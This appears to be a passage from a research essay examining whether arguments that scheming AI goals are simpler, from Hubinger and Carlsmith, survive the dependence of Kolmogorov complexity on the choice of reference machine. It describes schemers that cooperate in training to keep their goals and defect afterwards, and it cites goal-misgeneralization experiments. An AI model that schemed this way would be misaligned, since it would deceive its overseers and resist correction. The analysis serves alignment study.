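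If that is right, the 50-bit bound doesn't apply, because it depends on a world model full of ready-made concepts. The difference could be as large as the number of bits needed to define honesty in terms of physics. But it is hard to see how a real network could work this way. Getting from the laws of physics to what a group of developers wants would take an enormous amount of computation, and, as Hubinger notes, a network's size limits how long it can compute. Carlsmith's assumption seems closer to existing systems, since language models appear to represent many human concepts in their weights. The more of these concepts a network stores, the stronger Kirk's original objection becomes.

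### How much is a bit worth?

Carlsmith concludes that schemers probably can have simpler goals, other things being equal, but that the differences may be quite small. Fifty bits is small compared with a trillion parameters. Under the universal prior, however, a 50-bit difference means odds of about 10^15 to 1, whether the two programs are a hundred bits long or a trillion, because only the difference in length affects the odds.

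Whether the difference is negligible therefore depends on why training favours simple goals. Carlsmith prefers the explanation that simple goals free parameters for earning reward. Saving 50 parameters would then help as much as adding 50 to the network, which would be a tiny improvement for a network with a trillion parameters. Carlsmith thinks Hubinger makes a much stronger assumption, that training selects a model with probability proportional to its simplicity, but Carlsmith doesn't accept it.

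The disagreement is easier to see if one adds a weight w to the formula for the odds:

odds in favour of a over b ≈ 2^(w × (K_U(b) - K_U(a))).

With w = 1, this is the universal prior. A 50-bit advantage gives odds of 32 to 1 with w = 0.1, and about 1.4 to 1 with w = 0.01. Neither author estimates w. When Hubinger equated a factor of two in training pressure with one bit, he was in effect using w = 1. In a later online debate, he said that he used Kolmogorov complexity because it was simple to reason about, and that it is a badly inaccurate model of neural networks in some ways. He also said he had become more hopeful that experiments, rather than theory, would settle the question of scheming.

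Hubinger and Carlsmith could agree on the number of bits and still reach opposite conclusions. Suppose they both accepted a difference of 20 bits, which is well above the one or two bits that Hubinger would find surprising and well below Carlsmith's 50. That difference gives odds of a million to 1 if w = 1, but only 1.15 to 1 if w = 0.01.

There is some reason to doubt that w is large. If training selected very strongly for simple goals, and nothing else about the course of training mattered, the schemers it produced should have the simplest possible long-term goal. In Carlsmith's example, a network that collected gold coins throughout training would end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, because hydrogen has a shorter description in its world model. He finds this implausible, and in the usual stories about schemers, their goals have some connection to their training. One could reply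 that training makes the concepts it involves easier to point to. But training involves the intended goal and reward more than almost anything else, so this would make the aligned goals simpler too.

A large w would also weaken the motive for scheming. A schemer cooperates in training so that its goal will survive, but cooperation doesn't protect the goal if training keeps simplifying it anyway. Hubinger suggested to Carlsmith that the model might instead reason that there is some chance it is the model training favours, so it should act as that model would. Carlsmith replies that a model has little reason to think it is the favoured one if it can tell that its goal isn't yet the simplest.

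### The estimates beside the constant

Carlsmith's estimates are in parameters, but at his rate of one parameter per bit they can be compared with the translation constants. The bounds for translating in both directions add up to 747 bits for Tromp's minimal languages and roughly 20,000 to 200,000 bits for ordinary ones. The 50-bit limit is about a fifteenth of the smallest total, and the pointers in the database examples differ by even less. With differences this small, the invariance theorem can't settle which goal is simpler, even between languages as closely related as Tromp's. Carlsmith left open whether such constants matter to the argument, but judging by his own estimates, they seem to.

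His first estimate, a saving of a million bits, would have led to a different result. It is larger than any of these sums, so a schemer's goal that much simpler in Python would also be simpler in LISP. The gap falls below the constant only when the world model already contains the concepts that the goals use. If the world model consists of little more than physics, as Hubinger pictures it, the gap could still be large enough that the choice of language doesn't matter. If the network has already learned what honesty is, which is more realistic, the theorem doesn't determine which of the two goals is simpler.

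## Can a change of machine reverse which goal is simpler?

The invariance theorem allows two machines to disagree about which of two goals is simpler, but it doesn't prove that such machines exist. For any two goals, however, it is easy to construct a pair of machines that disagree.

### A machine that favours one goal

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller starts with a string s of a million coin flips, which almost certainly has no short program on an ordinary universal machine. He then defines a second machine that outputs s when its program is the single bit 0. If the program starts with a 1, it drops the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. The second machine is therefore also universal, since it can run any of the ordinary machine's programs with one extra bit. Yet the universal prior gives s a probability of about 2^-1,000,000 on the ordinary machine and more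 than 1/2 on the second.

The same trick works with a goal in place of s. Take any universal machine U and any goal b, and define V by

V(0) = b

V(1y) = U(y) for every program y.

Then K_V(b) is one bit, and every other string takes one bit more on V than on U. Suppose that goal a takes 1,000 bits on U and b takes 1,005. On U, a is five bits simpler, so the odds favour it by 32 to 1. On V, a takes 1,001 bits and b takes one, so the odds favour b by about 10^301 to 1.

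The same construction can rank several goals in any order. We give them the programs 00, 010, 0110 and so on, provided that none of them already has a program that short. Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, states more generally that the relative probabilities of any finite set of hypotheses under the universal prior depend entirely on the choice of language. In a related result, cited in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), Leike and Hutter show that for an agent that uses the universal prior to choose its actions, any behaviour in any environment is optimal on some universal machine.

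None of this contradicts the invariance theorem. As *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains, if we fix two machines and then look at longer and longer strings, the complexities per digit converge. But if we fix the string first and then choose the machines, the difference between its two complexities "can be literally anything". Debates about goals fit the second case, because people start with the goals and choose a machine afterwards, if they choose one at all.

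### Small differences take small changes

V looks rigged, and one could refuse to count such machines by pointing to an asymmetry. V needs one bit to imitate U, but U needs a full description of b to imitate V, which is about a thousand bits in the example. Müller hoped to define natural machines by this asymmetry, but he then proved that the method fails for the set of all universal machines.

Reversing a small difference in complexity can take a much smaller change of machine than reversing a large one. Suppose that a is simpler than b by d bits on U, and that b is simpler than a by at least one bit on V. The difference has then changed by at least d + 1 bits. It can't change by more than c_UV + c_VU, so the two constants must add up to at least d + 1. If d is five, constants that add up to six bits could be enough, but if d is a million, the machines have to be very different.

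A milder version of V does this. Instead of the program 0, it gives b a program of 1,000 zeros, which is as long as the shortest program for a on U. On V, b then takes 1,000 bits and a takes 1,001. The complexity of b has fallen by five bits and that of every other string has risen by one, so the theorem's two inequalities hold with constants of five and one. An actual interpreter for V would be longer than five bits, since it would have to contain b. The two machines never differ by more than five bits on any string, yet they rank a and b in opposite orders.

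Anyone who wants to rule out machines like this one would therefore need a standard of naturalness precise to within a few bits.

### The coin and the wall

Ordinary languages can differ by this much even when nobody designed them to. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the original experiment with the agent that learned to run to the edge of the level. The edge was a wall on the right, so the goals to compare are "reach the coin" and "reach the wall".

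Suppose two programmers each design a language for writing down goals in this game. In both languages, a goal is a four-bit instruction, "go to", followed by a word for the target. The first programmer expects a few kinds of object that could be almost anywhere in a level, so her language has four three-bit words for objects and 512 ten-bit words for positions. The second expects hundreds of kinds of object but only a few landmarks, such as the two side walls, the floor and the ceiling, so his language has 512 ten-bit words for objects and four three-bit words for positions. The first bit of each word shows whether the word is short or long, so both vocabularies are self-delimiting. Suppose too that both languages have enough other instructions to be universal, and that neither goal has a program shorter than its "go to" program.

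| | Object language | Position language |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | 4 + 3 = 7 bits | 4 + 10 = 14 bits |
| Reach the wall | 4 + 10 = 14 bits | 4 + 3 = 7 bits |
| K(wall) - K(coin) | +7 bits | -7 bits |
| Odds under the universal prior | 128 to 1 for the coin | 128 to 1 for the wall |

The complexity difference changes by 14 bits and the odds by a factor of 16,384. Both programmers gave short words to the things they expected to mention often, as any sensible designer would, without having these two goals in mind. A change of 14 bits is also small compared with the 747 bits that separate Tromp's two minimal languages.

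Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler by the standards of the network's own inductive bias. But here the only evidence that this bias resembles the position language is that the agent ran to the edge, which is the behaviour the bias is supposed to explain. Further tests also suggested that the agent's goal was "move right" rather than "move to the wall", and neither programmer has a word for "move right".

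In another of their experiments, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It took the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape, whereas Brown and Young's agents mostly followed shape. We could fit either result by choosing a language with short words for colours or one with short words for shapes, but if we choose the language after seeing the behaviour, we haven't used simplicity to predict it.

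### Grue

Nelson Goodman raised a version of this problem, which *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) applies to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. One hypothesis is "all emeralds are green". Another is "all emeralds found until 2020 are green, and all those found later are blue". Every emerald found before 2020 fits both, but the second looks more complicated because it mentions a date. If we define "grue" as green until 2020 and blue thereafter, and "bleen" as blue until 2020 and green thereafter, the second hypothesis becomes "all emeralds are grue". The first becomes "all emeralds found until 2020 are grue, and all those found later are bleen", so it now needs the date.

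Most people would dismiss the grue language as perverse, even if they found it hard to say why. They couldn't dismiss either language for the coin and the wall on those grounds, because both use ordinary concepts.

Schemers are closer to grue, because a description of a schemer's behaviour needs a clause about when it stops cooperating, just as a definition of "grue" in English needs a date. Hubinger instead describes the schemer's goal, and that description needs no such clause. So whether a schemer counts as simple depends partly on whether the language is built to describe behaviour or goals.

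### Classes of goals

Arguments about scheming usually compare whole classes of goals, and one might hope that a large class is less sensitive to the choice of machine. Write W_U(A) for the total weight that the universal prior on U gives to the goals in class A. Any program for one of these goals on V becomes a program on U if we put the interpreter in front of it, which divides its weight by 2^c_UV. Adding up all the programs gives

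W_U(A) ≥ 2^-c_UV × W_V(A),

and the same holds with the machines exchanged. The odds between two classes can therefore shift by a factor of up to 2^(c_UV + c_VU), exactly the limit for two single goals.

However large a class of goals is, some machine gives more weight to a competing class. If V has a one-bit program for a single goal in class B, then B has a weight of more than 1/2 on V. That leaves less than 1/2 for all the goals in A combined, even if there are infinitely many of them.

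With less extreme machines, though, a class can be more stable than its members. In the object language, the four short words for objects have a combined weight of 4/8, and the 512 long words for positions have a combined weight of 512/1024, so each class gets 1/2. The same is true in the position language with the roles exchanged. Changing languages reverses the 128 to 1 odds between the coin and the wall, but the odds between "some object" and "some position" stay even because both programmers gave each class the same total weight.

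This stability disappears if the language lengthens or shortens the descriptions of a whole class of goals. Schemers all need goals that reach beyond training. If referring to anything after training takes 20 extra bits, each of those goals becomes about a million times less probable, and the total probability of the class falls by the same factor, however many goals it contains.

Class A keeps its advantage over class B after a change of machine from U to V if that advantage in bits, log2(W_U(A)/W_U(B)), is greater than c_UV + c_VU for every V that someone might reasonably propose. However many goals A contains, a single goal in B with a 50-bit pointer limits the advantage to 50 bits, which is far too few to withstand a switch between Tromp's languages. A's advantage could be safe only if every goal in B took many hundreds of bits to specify.

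### Does the choice of machine wash out?

Defenders of the universal prior usually reply that the choice of machine matters only at the beginning. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concedes that, for any continuation of a short sequence of data, one can always find a machine that predicts it. It also suggests putting prior knowledge, in the extreme case all of science, in front of the data so that the sequence is never short.

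Bayes' rule shows when more data will help:

odds after the data = odds before the data × P(data | a) / P(data | b).

For goals that agree throughout training, the last ratio is 1. So after a million levels with the coin beside the wall, the first programmer still gives odds of 128 to 1 for the coin, and the second still gives the same odds for the wall. Muhlstein proves more generally that for any finite amount of data, and any finite set of hypotheses that fit it, a suitable language can give those hypotheses any relative description lengths.

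Data that distinguish the goals can quickly outweigh a prior preference for one of them. If each level with the coin in a new place made the observed behaviour twice as probable under one goal as under the other, seven such levels would cancel a seven-bit prior favouring the other. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents were much more likely to pursue the coin when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough to make an agent pursue coins anywhere. Training doesn't always change an agent's behaviour this quickly. In a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese, the agent kept using the upper right corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

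Levels that don't separate the goals provide no such evidence, however many there are. In two of the three tasks in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, every training method scored well on such levels, including methods whose agents pursued the wrong goal elsewhere. Similarly, Brown and Young's agents were trained on one object and then another, and they still valued features of the first after the second round, even when the two objects had no features in common. The second round rewarded them for reaching the new object but never made them choose between the two, so it provided no evidence against the old preference.

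Putting all of science in front of the data would help only if science included something that distinguishes the goals. Facts about coins and walls fit both. Records of how similar networks had behaved after training could favour one, but that preference would then come mainly from the records rather than from the goal's simplicity.

Even where convergence is guaranteed, it may come too late. Sterkenburg gives a bound for a predictor that averages over many hypotheses. Its total loss, measured in bits, exceeds that of any one hypothesis by at most -log2 of that hypothesis's initial weight. Suppose the first programmer considers only the coin and the wall, and the agent seeks the wall. She gave the wall a weight of 1/129, so her extra loss is at most about seven bits. But she loses all seven in the first level where the coin is away from the wall. A schemer could do serious damage in the first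 situation where the two goals lead to different behavior.

The long-run guarantee doesn't favour natural machines either. Sterkenburg argues that the predictor is reliable because it gives some weight to every computable pattern, and that its preference for simplicity doesn't make it more reliable. A predictor built on the rigged machine V also gives some weight to every computable pattern, so it has the same guarantee.

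### Convergence or computation

Another weakness of the washing-out reply is that nobody can compute the universal prior. Its defenders answer that we can use computable approximations. The two replies may each be reasonable, but they don't work together.

The conflict comes from an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, which Sterkenburg presents in a simple form. For any computable method of predicting the next bit of a sequence, we can build a computable sequence that the method never learns to predict. At each step, we use the method's predictions to add a bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the method is. A computable prior must therefore give a probability of zero to at least one computable sequence.

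Two approximations to the universal prior may assign zero probability to different sequences. The theorem that guarantees convergence requires both priors to assign zero probability to the same events. Otherwise their predictions may never converge, and the same evidence can even move them further apart. So a defender of the reply can either keep the guarantee with a prior that no person or computer could use, or use an approximation without the guarantee. Insisting that all acceptable approximations rule out the same sequences would be a substantive assumption about the world, which a universal prior should not need.

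Training a neural network is a computation, so any prior it embodies is on the computable side of this dilemma. The more serious problem for comparing goals is that if two goals fit the training data equally well, the data can't decide between them, even for someone who could compute the universal prior exactly.

### An argument for any reasonable language

An argument about the simplicity of goals might avoid the problem if it held in every reasonable language. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) attempt such an argument for human goals in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They imagine an observer who knows a person's policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation, and wants to infer what the person values. They split the policy into a reward function R, which represents the person's values, and a planner p, which turns a reward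 function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) is the observed policy.

Far too many pairs fit. One pairs a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy with a reward that is always zero. Another pairs a planner that always picks the best immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. A third reverses both parts of the second, so its planner minimises a reward that penalises what the person does. Any pair (p, R) also has a mirror image (-p, -R), in which the person has the opposite values but is bad at pursuing them in a way that produces the same behaviour. Further observation can't help, because the observer already knows everything the person would do.

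Armstrong and Mindermann admit that the sensible pair is the simplest in some languages, such as one that encodes it as "0" and makes all the others very long, which is Müller's trick again. They therefore restrict their claim to c-reasonable languages, in which certain basic operations, such as reversing both signs or building one of the three degenerate pairs from a given pair, never add more than c bits. In ordinary programming languages, these operations need only a little code. In every c-reasonable language, the three degenerate pairs are therefore within c bits of the simplest pair that fits, and every pair is within c bits of its mirror image.

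The result holds in every language that meets the paper's definition of reasonable, but it depends heavily on that definition and on the size of c. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, noted that the constant in the submitted version could be large and asked for an upper bound. The paper's definition relies on intuition, counting a language as reasonable if c feels low enough.

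Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that complexity can't distinguish a person's values from their opposite. Under the universal prior this doesn't follow, because a pair and its mirror image can still differ by up to c bits. With c = 20, the sensible pair could be about a million times as probable as its mirror image. But another language could reverse the result. If we change any c-reasonable language so that both signs flip whenever a program outputs a pair, the new language is c-reasonable with the same c, and it makes the mirror image simpler by exactly as many bits as the sensible pair was before. The two complexities are close in both languages, but which one is lower depends on the language.

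Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, on qualitative grounds, that the sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. A sensible pair has to specify the exact size of every bias, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, and even within one person over time. And nobody has found a simple procedure for inferring people's values from their behaviour, despite a very long search.

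These are good reasons to think that the sensible pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too, and the sensible pair might be the shortest way to generate it. In that case the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer, which is consistent with everything Armstrong and Mindermann prove. The conjecture holds only if the sensible pair contains a lot of information beyond what it takes to produce the behaviour. With several hundred thousand extra bits, the degenerate pairs would be simpler in any everyday programming language, but with only a few dozen, the answer could again depend on the language.

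## Is there a natural machine that everyone should use?

Two people who disagree about which goal is simpler could settle it if they had a reason to use the same machine. Despite Kolmogorov's doubts, researchers have looked for a natural machine or tried to tighten the definition to exclude odd ones.

### Machines that mislead an agent for ever

A predictor doesn't need a natural machine if it gets enough data. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the predictor succeeds in the long run "even for terrible choices" of machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that agents have no such guarantee. It studies AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which starts from a universal prior over all computable environments and always takes the action with the highest expected reward.

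For any computable rule of behaviour, however foolish, Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior that gives most of its weight to one environment. This environment behaves like a normal one until the agent first breaks the rule, and after that it gives no reward. If AIXI assigns it a probability of 99%, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then breaking the rule is worth at most 0.01, so AIXI obeys as long as it expects more than that from obeying. The 99% never changes while AIXI obeys, because the two environments look identical until the rule is broken. Training likewise never changes the odds between two goals that agree throughout it.

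Another of their priors makes every action equally good for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. They concede that the machine behind it is unnatural, because even its shortest program is longer than m bits. Banning machines that have no short programs would exclude this prior but not the one with the threat, which weights the threatening environment as if it had a program of about one bit. Leike and Hutter call the choice of machine a big open question with no answer in sight.

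### Letting machines emulate one another

One sign of a rigged machine is that imitating it takes a long prefix. Müller tried to turn this into a measure of naturalness. Once a universal machine has read a bit, it behaves like another machine that takes only the rest of the input. At least one of the two machines it can become, after a 0 or after a 1, is also universal. Müller therefore imagines a random walk that starts at any universal machine and moves to one of these two machines at each step. If both are universal, a coin flip decides between them. If only one is, the walk moves to that one.

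This walk is a Markov chain, meaning that each step depends only on the current position. Many Markov chains have a stationary distribution, which gives the fixed share of time the walk spends at each position in the long run, wherever it began. If the walk among machines had one, each machine's share could serve as its natural weight, and the natural probability of a string x would be the weighted average of P_U(x) over all universal machines U. The machine that outputs a million stored coin flips when it reads a 0 would get very little weight. The walk leaves it at the first step, because only a 1 leads to a universal machine, and getting back would take about a million coin flips that all land the right way.

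But the walk has no stationary distribution, because it can get lost. Müller constructs an endless series of machines M1, M2, M3 and so on. M1 reads one bit, M2 reads two bits, and the i-th machine reads i bits. If all of these bits are zeros, the machine turns into an ordinary universal machine, so every machine in the series is itself universal. If any of the bits is a one, it turns into the next machine in the series. The chance of leaving the series is 1/2 at M1, 1/4 at M2, 1/8 at M3 and so on. The chance of never leaving is therefore

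1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × ... ≈ 0.29.

Every universal machine can turn into M1, so a walk from any starting point can enter the series. At least 29% of the walks that reach M1 never come back. In the long run, the share of time a walk spends at any particular machine is zero. Müller compares the construction to a computer virus, since each machine in the series mostly emulates slightly modified copies of itself.

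The method does work on some smaller sets of machines. In Müller's example, every machine in the set has a reset word, a short string of bits that turns it into one chosen machine whenever the string appears in the input. The walk therefore keeps returning to the chosen machine. With a reset word of two bits, that machine gets at least a quarter of the total weight. But Müller had to choose the machine and the reset word himself. Someone who prefers LISP or Python could choose an interpreter for that language instead.

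### Renaming the outputs

Müller also argues against treating any one of these smaller sets as the natural one, because renaming the outputs of its machines gives another set that the mathematics favours equally. Let σ be a computable rule that renames every string, using each string as a new name exactly once. If we replace each machine in a set with one that runs the original and then applies σ to the output, the new machines emulate one another through exactly the same prefixes as the old ones. So if the old set had a stationary distribution, the new set has one too, and it gives σ(x) the probability that the old set gave x.

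Putting all the renamed machines into one large set doesn't help. By symmetry, each string would then have the same probability as every string it could be renamed to. There are infinitely many of these, and infinitely many equal probabilities can add up to 1 or less only if they are all zero. So a set of machines that is symmetric under every renaming can't have a stationary distribution. Milder symmetries don't cause this problem. For example, if the set contains, for every machine, another that flips each bit of the output, then 10111 and 01000 get the same probability, whereas a single machine might have arbitrarily given one of them a higher probability.

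Agreeing on a machine does little good unless people also agree on how to encode goals as strings. Müller gives a similar example of a box of gas, whose state can be written with the positions of the particles before their velocities or after them. Suppose two people use the same machine U, but one encodes "reach the coin" as the string x and "reach the wall" as the string y, while the other does the reverse. If x is seven bits simpler than y on U, the first person gets odds of 128 to 1 for the coin, and the second gets the same odds for the wall. Keeping one encoding and swapping x and y in the outputs of U would have the same effect.

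An encoding that swaps two particular goals is as contrived as a machine with a goal built in. But neither an English sentence nor a function from camera images to rewards seems a contrived way to encode a goal, and the complexities measured under these two encodings could easily differ by a few bits. To show that one encoding is more natural, we would need a measure of simplicity for encodings, and defining that measure would again require choosing a reference machine.

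Müller concludes that every attempt to get rid of the constants must fail. His theorems cover only his own method. For other methods he relies on the renaming argument, which assumes that nothing outside the mathematics favours one set of names. That assumption seems right for strings in general, but it may not hold for the goals of a neural network, because the network receives its inputs in a fixed format, and gradient descent changes weights rather than anyone's description of a goal.

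### Stricter definitions

A more modest approach is to require more of the reference machine without singling one out. Textbooks differ on whether it must be universal or only optimal. A machine U is optimal if, for every machine V, K_U(x) is never more than a constant above K_V(x). By the invariance theorem, every universal machine is optimal, but some optimal machines are not universal, such as those that accept only programs of even length. If requiring universality ruled out some of the stranger ways of measuring complexity, that would be a reason to require it.

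Requiring a reference machine to be universal, and not just optimal, doesn't narrow the choice of complexity measures. Bauwens and colleagues prove that for every optimal machine D, some universal machine gives every string exactly the same complexity as D does. The proof changes what D does with programs that start with d zeros, for some large number d. An n-bit program of this kind can be described more briefly by stating d and then listing the remaining n - d bits. Its output therefore has a shorter description too, so the program is never the shortest one for any string. We can use these programs to run a universal machine instead without making any string more complex. If d is large enough, the new programs are also too long to make any string simpler.

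This proof is for plain complexity, where programs needn't be self-delimiting. Bauwens and colleagues prove the same result for self-delimiting programs, and extend it to conditional complexity when the programs form a prefix-free code. A strictly universal machine can therefore still have only even complexities.

The stricter demand of universality does affect the weights in the universal prior. Bauwens and colleagues report an example by J. Miller of an optimal machine on which the weight of every string is an exact power of two. On that machine, a difference in bits converts into odds exactly, without the usual constant factor. On a universal machine, the weight of every string is a random number in the technical sense, so it can't be a power of two. Requiring universality therefore excludes a machine that would have been convenient for comparing goals, but still allows all the strange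 complexity functions.

People could also settle on a language by convention. Bauwens and colleagues point out that "x is simpler than y" would then have an objective, if somewhat arbitrary, meaning. Candidates include Levin's machine, Tromp's combinatory logic and a version of LISP that Chaitin designed in the 1980s. Chaitin used his to write out an equation for a particular random number, but nobody else seems to have made essential use of it. With a convention, everyone would mean the same thing by a goal's complexity, but training would not be any more likely to favour goals with low complexity.

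### The simplest machine

People who use the universal prior informally often have something like Python or a small Turing machine in mind, and would defend the choice by calling these simple, but Kolmogorov complexity was supposed to define "simple". If a machine counts as simple when its interpreter is short, we need another machine to run the interpreter, and the answer depends on that second machine. Measuring each machine on itself doesn't help, because every machine simulates itself with an empty prefix and so scores zero. We could count the states of a Turing machine or the symbols in the definition of lambda calculus, but there is no agreed way to convert between the two counts.

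Suppose everyone did agree on a reference machine R, and accepted any other machine that could imitate R, and that R could imitate, with a prefix of at most k bits. Two accepted machines could then imitate each other through R with at most 2k bits. Their translation constants could add up to 4k bits, so they could disagree by that much about the difference between two goals. If k is 20, they could disagree by 80 bits, which is more than Carlsmith's 50-bit limit on how much simpler a schemer's goal could be. To guarantee that all accepted machines agree about a five-bit difference, k would have to be 1, and a rule that strict is hardly different from choosing R.

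Some people accept all this but still hold that some things are objectively simpler than others, whatever language one uses to describe them. On this view, called simplicity realism, we can recognise a reasonable machine even though nobody can yet define one. The view has some appeal, since almost everyone finds "green" simpler than "grue". But our sense of simplicity comes from brains that evolved and learned in one particular world, and it may reflect those brains more than simplicity itself. It is also far too coarse to settle small differences. Few people have any intuition about whether Python is more natural than LISP, let alone about which is right when the complexities they assign differ by five bits.

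Others instead choose the machine to suit what they already believe. They recommend a language like Python, for example, if the known laws of physics are short in it. Many Bayesians would see nothing wrong with this in principle. On what Sterkenburg describes as their establishment view, a prior expresses a person's assumptions, which nobody can justify in any absolute sense. But a machine chosen this way only reflects the beliefs that went into choosing it. To use it as evidence about schemers, someone would first have to show that it correctly predicts the behaviour of networks she hadn't looked at when she chose it.

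Any prior over goals amounts to a preference for simplicity in some language. Such a language gives each goal a code word of about log2(1/p) bits, where p is the goal's prior probability. A goal with a probability of 1/1000 gets a word of about ten bits, and the most probable goals get the shortest words. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, conclude from this that "simplicity" can stand for any preference. Carlsmith calls this trivial simplicity.

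### What an observer can already reach

Ebtekar and colleagues therefore give up on absolute simplicity and ask instead what is accessible to a particular observer. They illustrate the idea with an unknown function f whose inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18. We know that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and want to predict f(0). There are 19^16 functions that fit, including f(x) = x, which predicts 0, and f(x) = x + (x - 4)(x - 8)(x - 11), taking the remainder after division by 19, which predicts 9. Anyone could write a program that settles on the first function after a single data point, but singling out the second requires already having information equivalent to all three points. Ebtekar and colleagues prefer the first function for this reason, not because it is simple in itself.

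What is accessible depends on what the observer already has. Someone with nothing needs the full text of *Hamlet*. Someone with the right software needs only a compressed file, someone with an internet connection needs only a one-line download command, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only the words "Text of Hamlet". Ebtekar and colleagues call all of an observer's information her information vantage point. They model it as a universal machine U with access to a string q, which might contain everything on her computer and a snapshot of the Web. In effect, they replace K_U(x) with the conditional complexity K_U(x|q).

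Their main theorem compares a universal predictor that has access to q with any rival predictor. Let p be the rival's code. The universal predictor's total loss, in bits, exceeds the rival's by at most

K_U(data | q) - K_U(data | p and q) + a constant,

where K_U stands for a close relative of Kolmogorov complexity. The difference between the first two terms is the number of bits by which having the rival's code shortens the description of the data. The proof rests on the fact that a universal predictor with access to p could simply run the rival, and so would do about as well. The rival's advantage therefore can't be much larger than what the universal predictor would gain from access to p. A rival that wins by a large margin must contain information about the data that is missing from q, such as a copy of the answers, and no short program can create such information.

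Ebtekar and colleagues think this also settles the choice of language, because q contains interpreters for all known languages. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) calls dependence on a language the main limitation of Solomonoff's theory and describes Ebtekar and colleagues' proposal as a possible solution. The proposal makes the constants much smaller, because a program can give the address of an interpreter in q instead of including the whole interpreter. If q holds a trillion files, an address takes about 40 bits. Two languages with access to q could simulate each other with about 40 bits in each direction, plus a few instructions for fetching and running the file. Without q, ordinary languages would need 10^4 to 10^5 bits.

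But the sum of the two constants is still at least 80 bits, and the constant in the theorem still depends on U. Ebtekar and colleagues note that one can choose U so that their constants are small, so the choice of machine still matters, though on a smaller scale. The layout of q matters too. They mention Borges's imaginary library of all possible books, where the directions to *Hamlet* would be as long as the play itself unless the librarians had put it on an altar. Similarly, if the address of the file on gold coins is 13 bits shorter than that of the file on honesty, gold coins are 13 bits easier to specify only because of how someone organised the files.

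The theorem is also about an observer's predictions, whereas the simplicity argument is about what training produces. A goal that a researcher with a web browser can specify in a few bits may take many more for the network she is training. To apply the idea to training, q would have to contain what the network has. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest including common computing operations for an untrained network, and the training data or the weights for a partly trained one. Each network would then have a different reference machine, so there would be no single machine that everyone should use.

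### Do ordinary machines agree in practice?

Even without a natural machine, the machines people use might give similar enough measures of complexity. A group of researchers has tested this on short strings. They ran large numbers of very simple machines and counted how often each string came out, since no algorithm can find the shortest program for every string. By the coding theorem, simpler strings should come out more often, and a string that comes out eight times as often as another counts as three bits simpler.

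Small Turing machines are convenient for this because one can list them all. A machine with four states and two symbols has a table with eight entries, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each entry can be filled in 18 ways, 16 of which write a symbol, move left or right and go to one of the four states, and two of which halt. That makes 18^8 different machines, or 11,019,960,576, the figure given in *An algorithmic information-theoretic approach to the behaviour of financial markets* (2010). There are about 2,400 times as many machines with five states. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) estimated how often these machines output each string. Nobody knew at the time how long a five-state machine could run before halting, so the researchers had to estimate when to give up on one.

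They then compared these frequencies with those from smaller Turing machines, and reported strong evidence that the method is robust. Several studies of this kind compare two rankings of strings with Spearman's rank correlation coefficient. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) gives the formula

ρ = 1 - 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² - 1)),

where n is the number of strings and d is the difference between a string's positions in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1, exactly opposite rankings give -1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

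Strings can move a good deal between the rankings even when the coefficient is high. If it is 0.93, the typical shift (the root mean square of d) is about 11% of the length of the list. If the positions are related roughly as two normally distributed quantities are, about one pair of strings in nine changes order between the rankings, though most of these pairs would have been close together to begin with. Comparing small Turing machines with slightly larger ones is also an easy test, since both sets work in the same way.

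Zenil and Delahaye (2009), in *On the Algorithmic Nature of the World*, compared the outputs of 2,000 Turing machines with three states, 2,000 cellular automata and 2,000 tag systems. A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all change at once, each according to the state of its neighbours. A tag system repeatedly deletes symbols from the front of a string and adds others at the end. The Turing machines and automata ran for 100 steps, once from a background of zeros and once from a background of ones. Zenil and Delahaye cut the outputs into strings of four to seven bits, ranked these by frequency, and compared the rankings with each other and with rankings of strings from photographs, human genes and the files on a hard drive. They reported statistical correlations. An earlier study, *On the Kolmogorov-Chaitin Complexity for short sequences* (2007), found that the frequencies from small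 Turing machines and simple cellular automata converge for strings of four bits.

These results are some evidence, because none of the machines was designed to match the others, and a list of small machines can't include one with a million stored coin flips. But there are only 16 strings of four bits. If a string counts as equally complex when we reverse it or exchange its zeros and ones, they fall into six groups, so the machines' results have little room to differ.

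Rank correlation is also a poor guide to close comparisons. If the 128 strings of seven bits are ranked, and the first then swaps places with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, the order within every pair is reversed, yet the correlation between the two rankings is still 0.9996. Rankings don't show how many bits separate two strings, either. If one string comes out twice as often as another on one kind of machine and 32 times as often on a second kind, the order is the same, but the difference is one bit on the first kind and five on the second.

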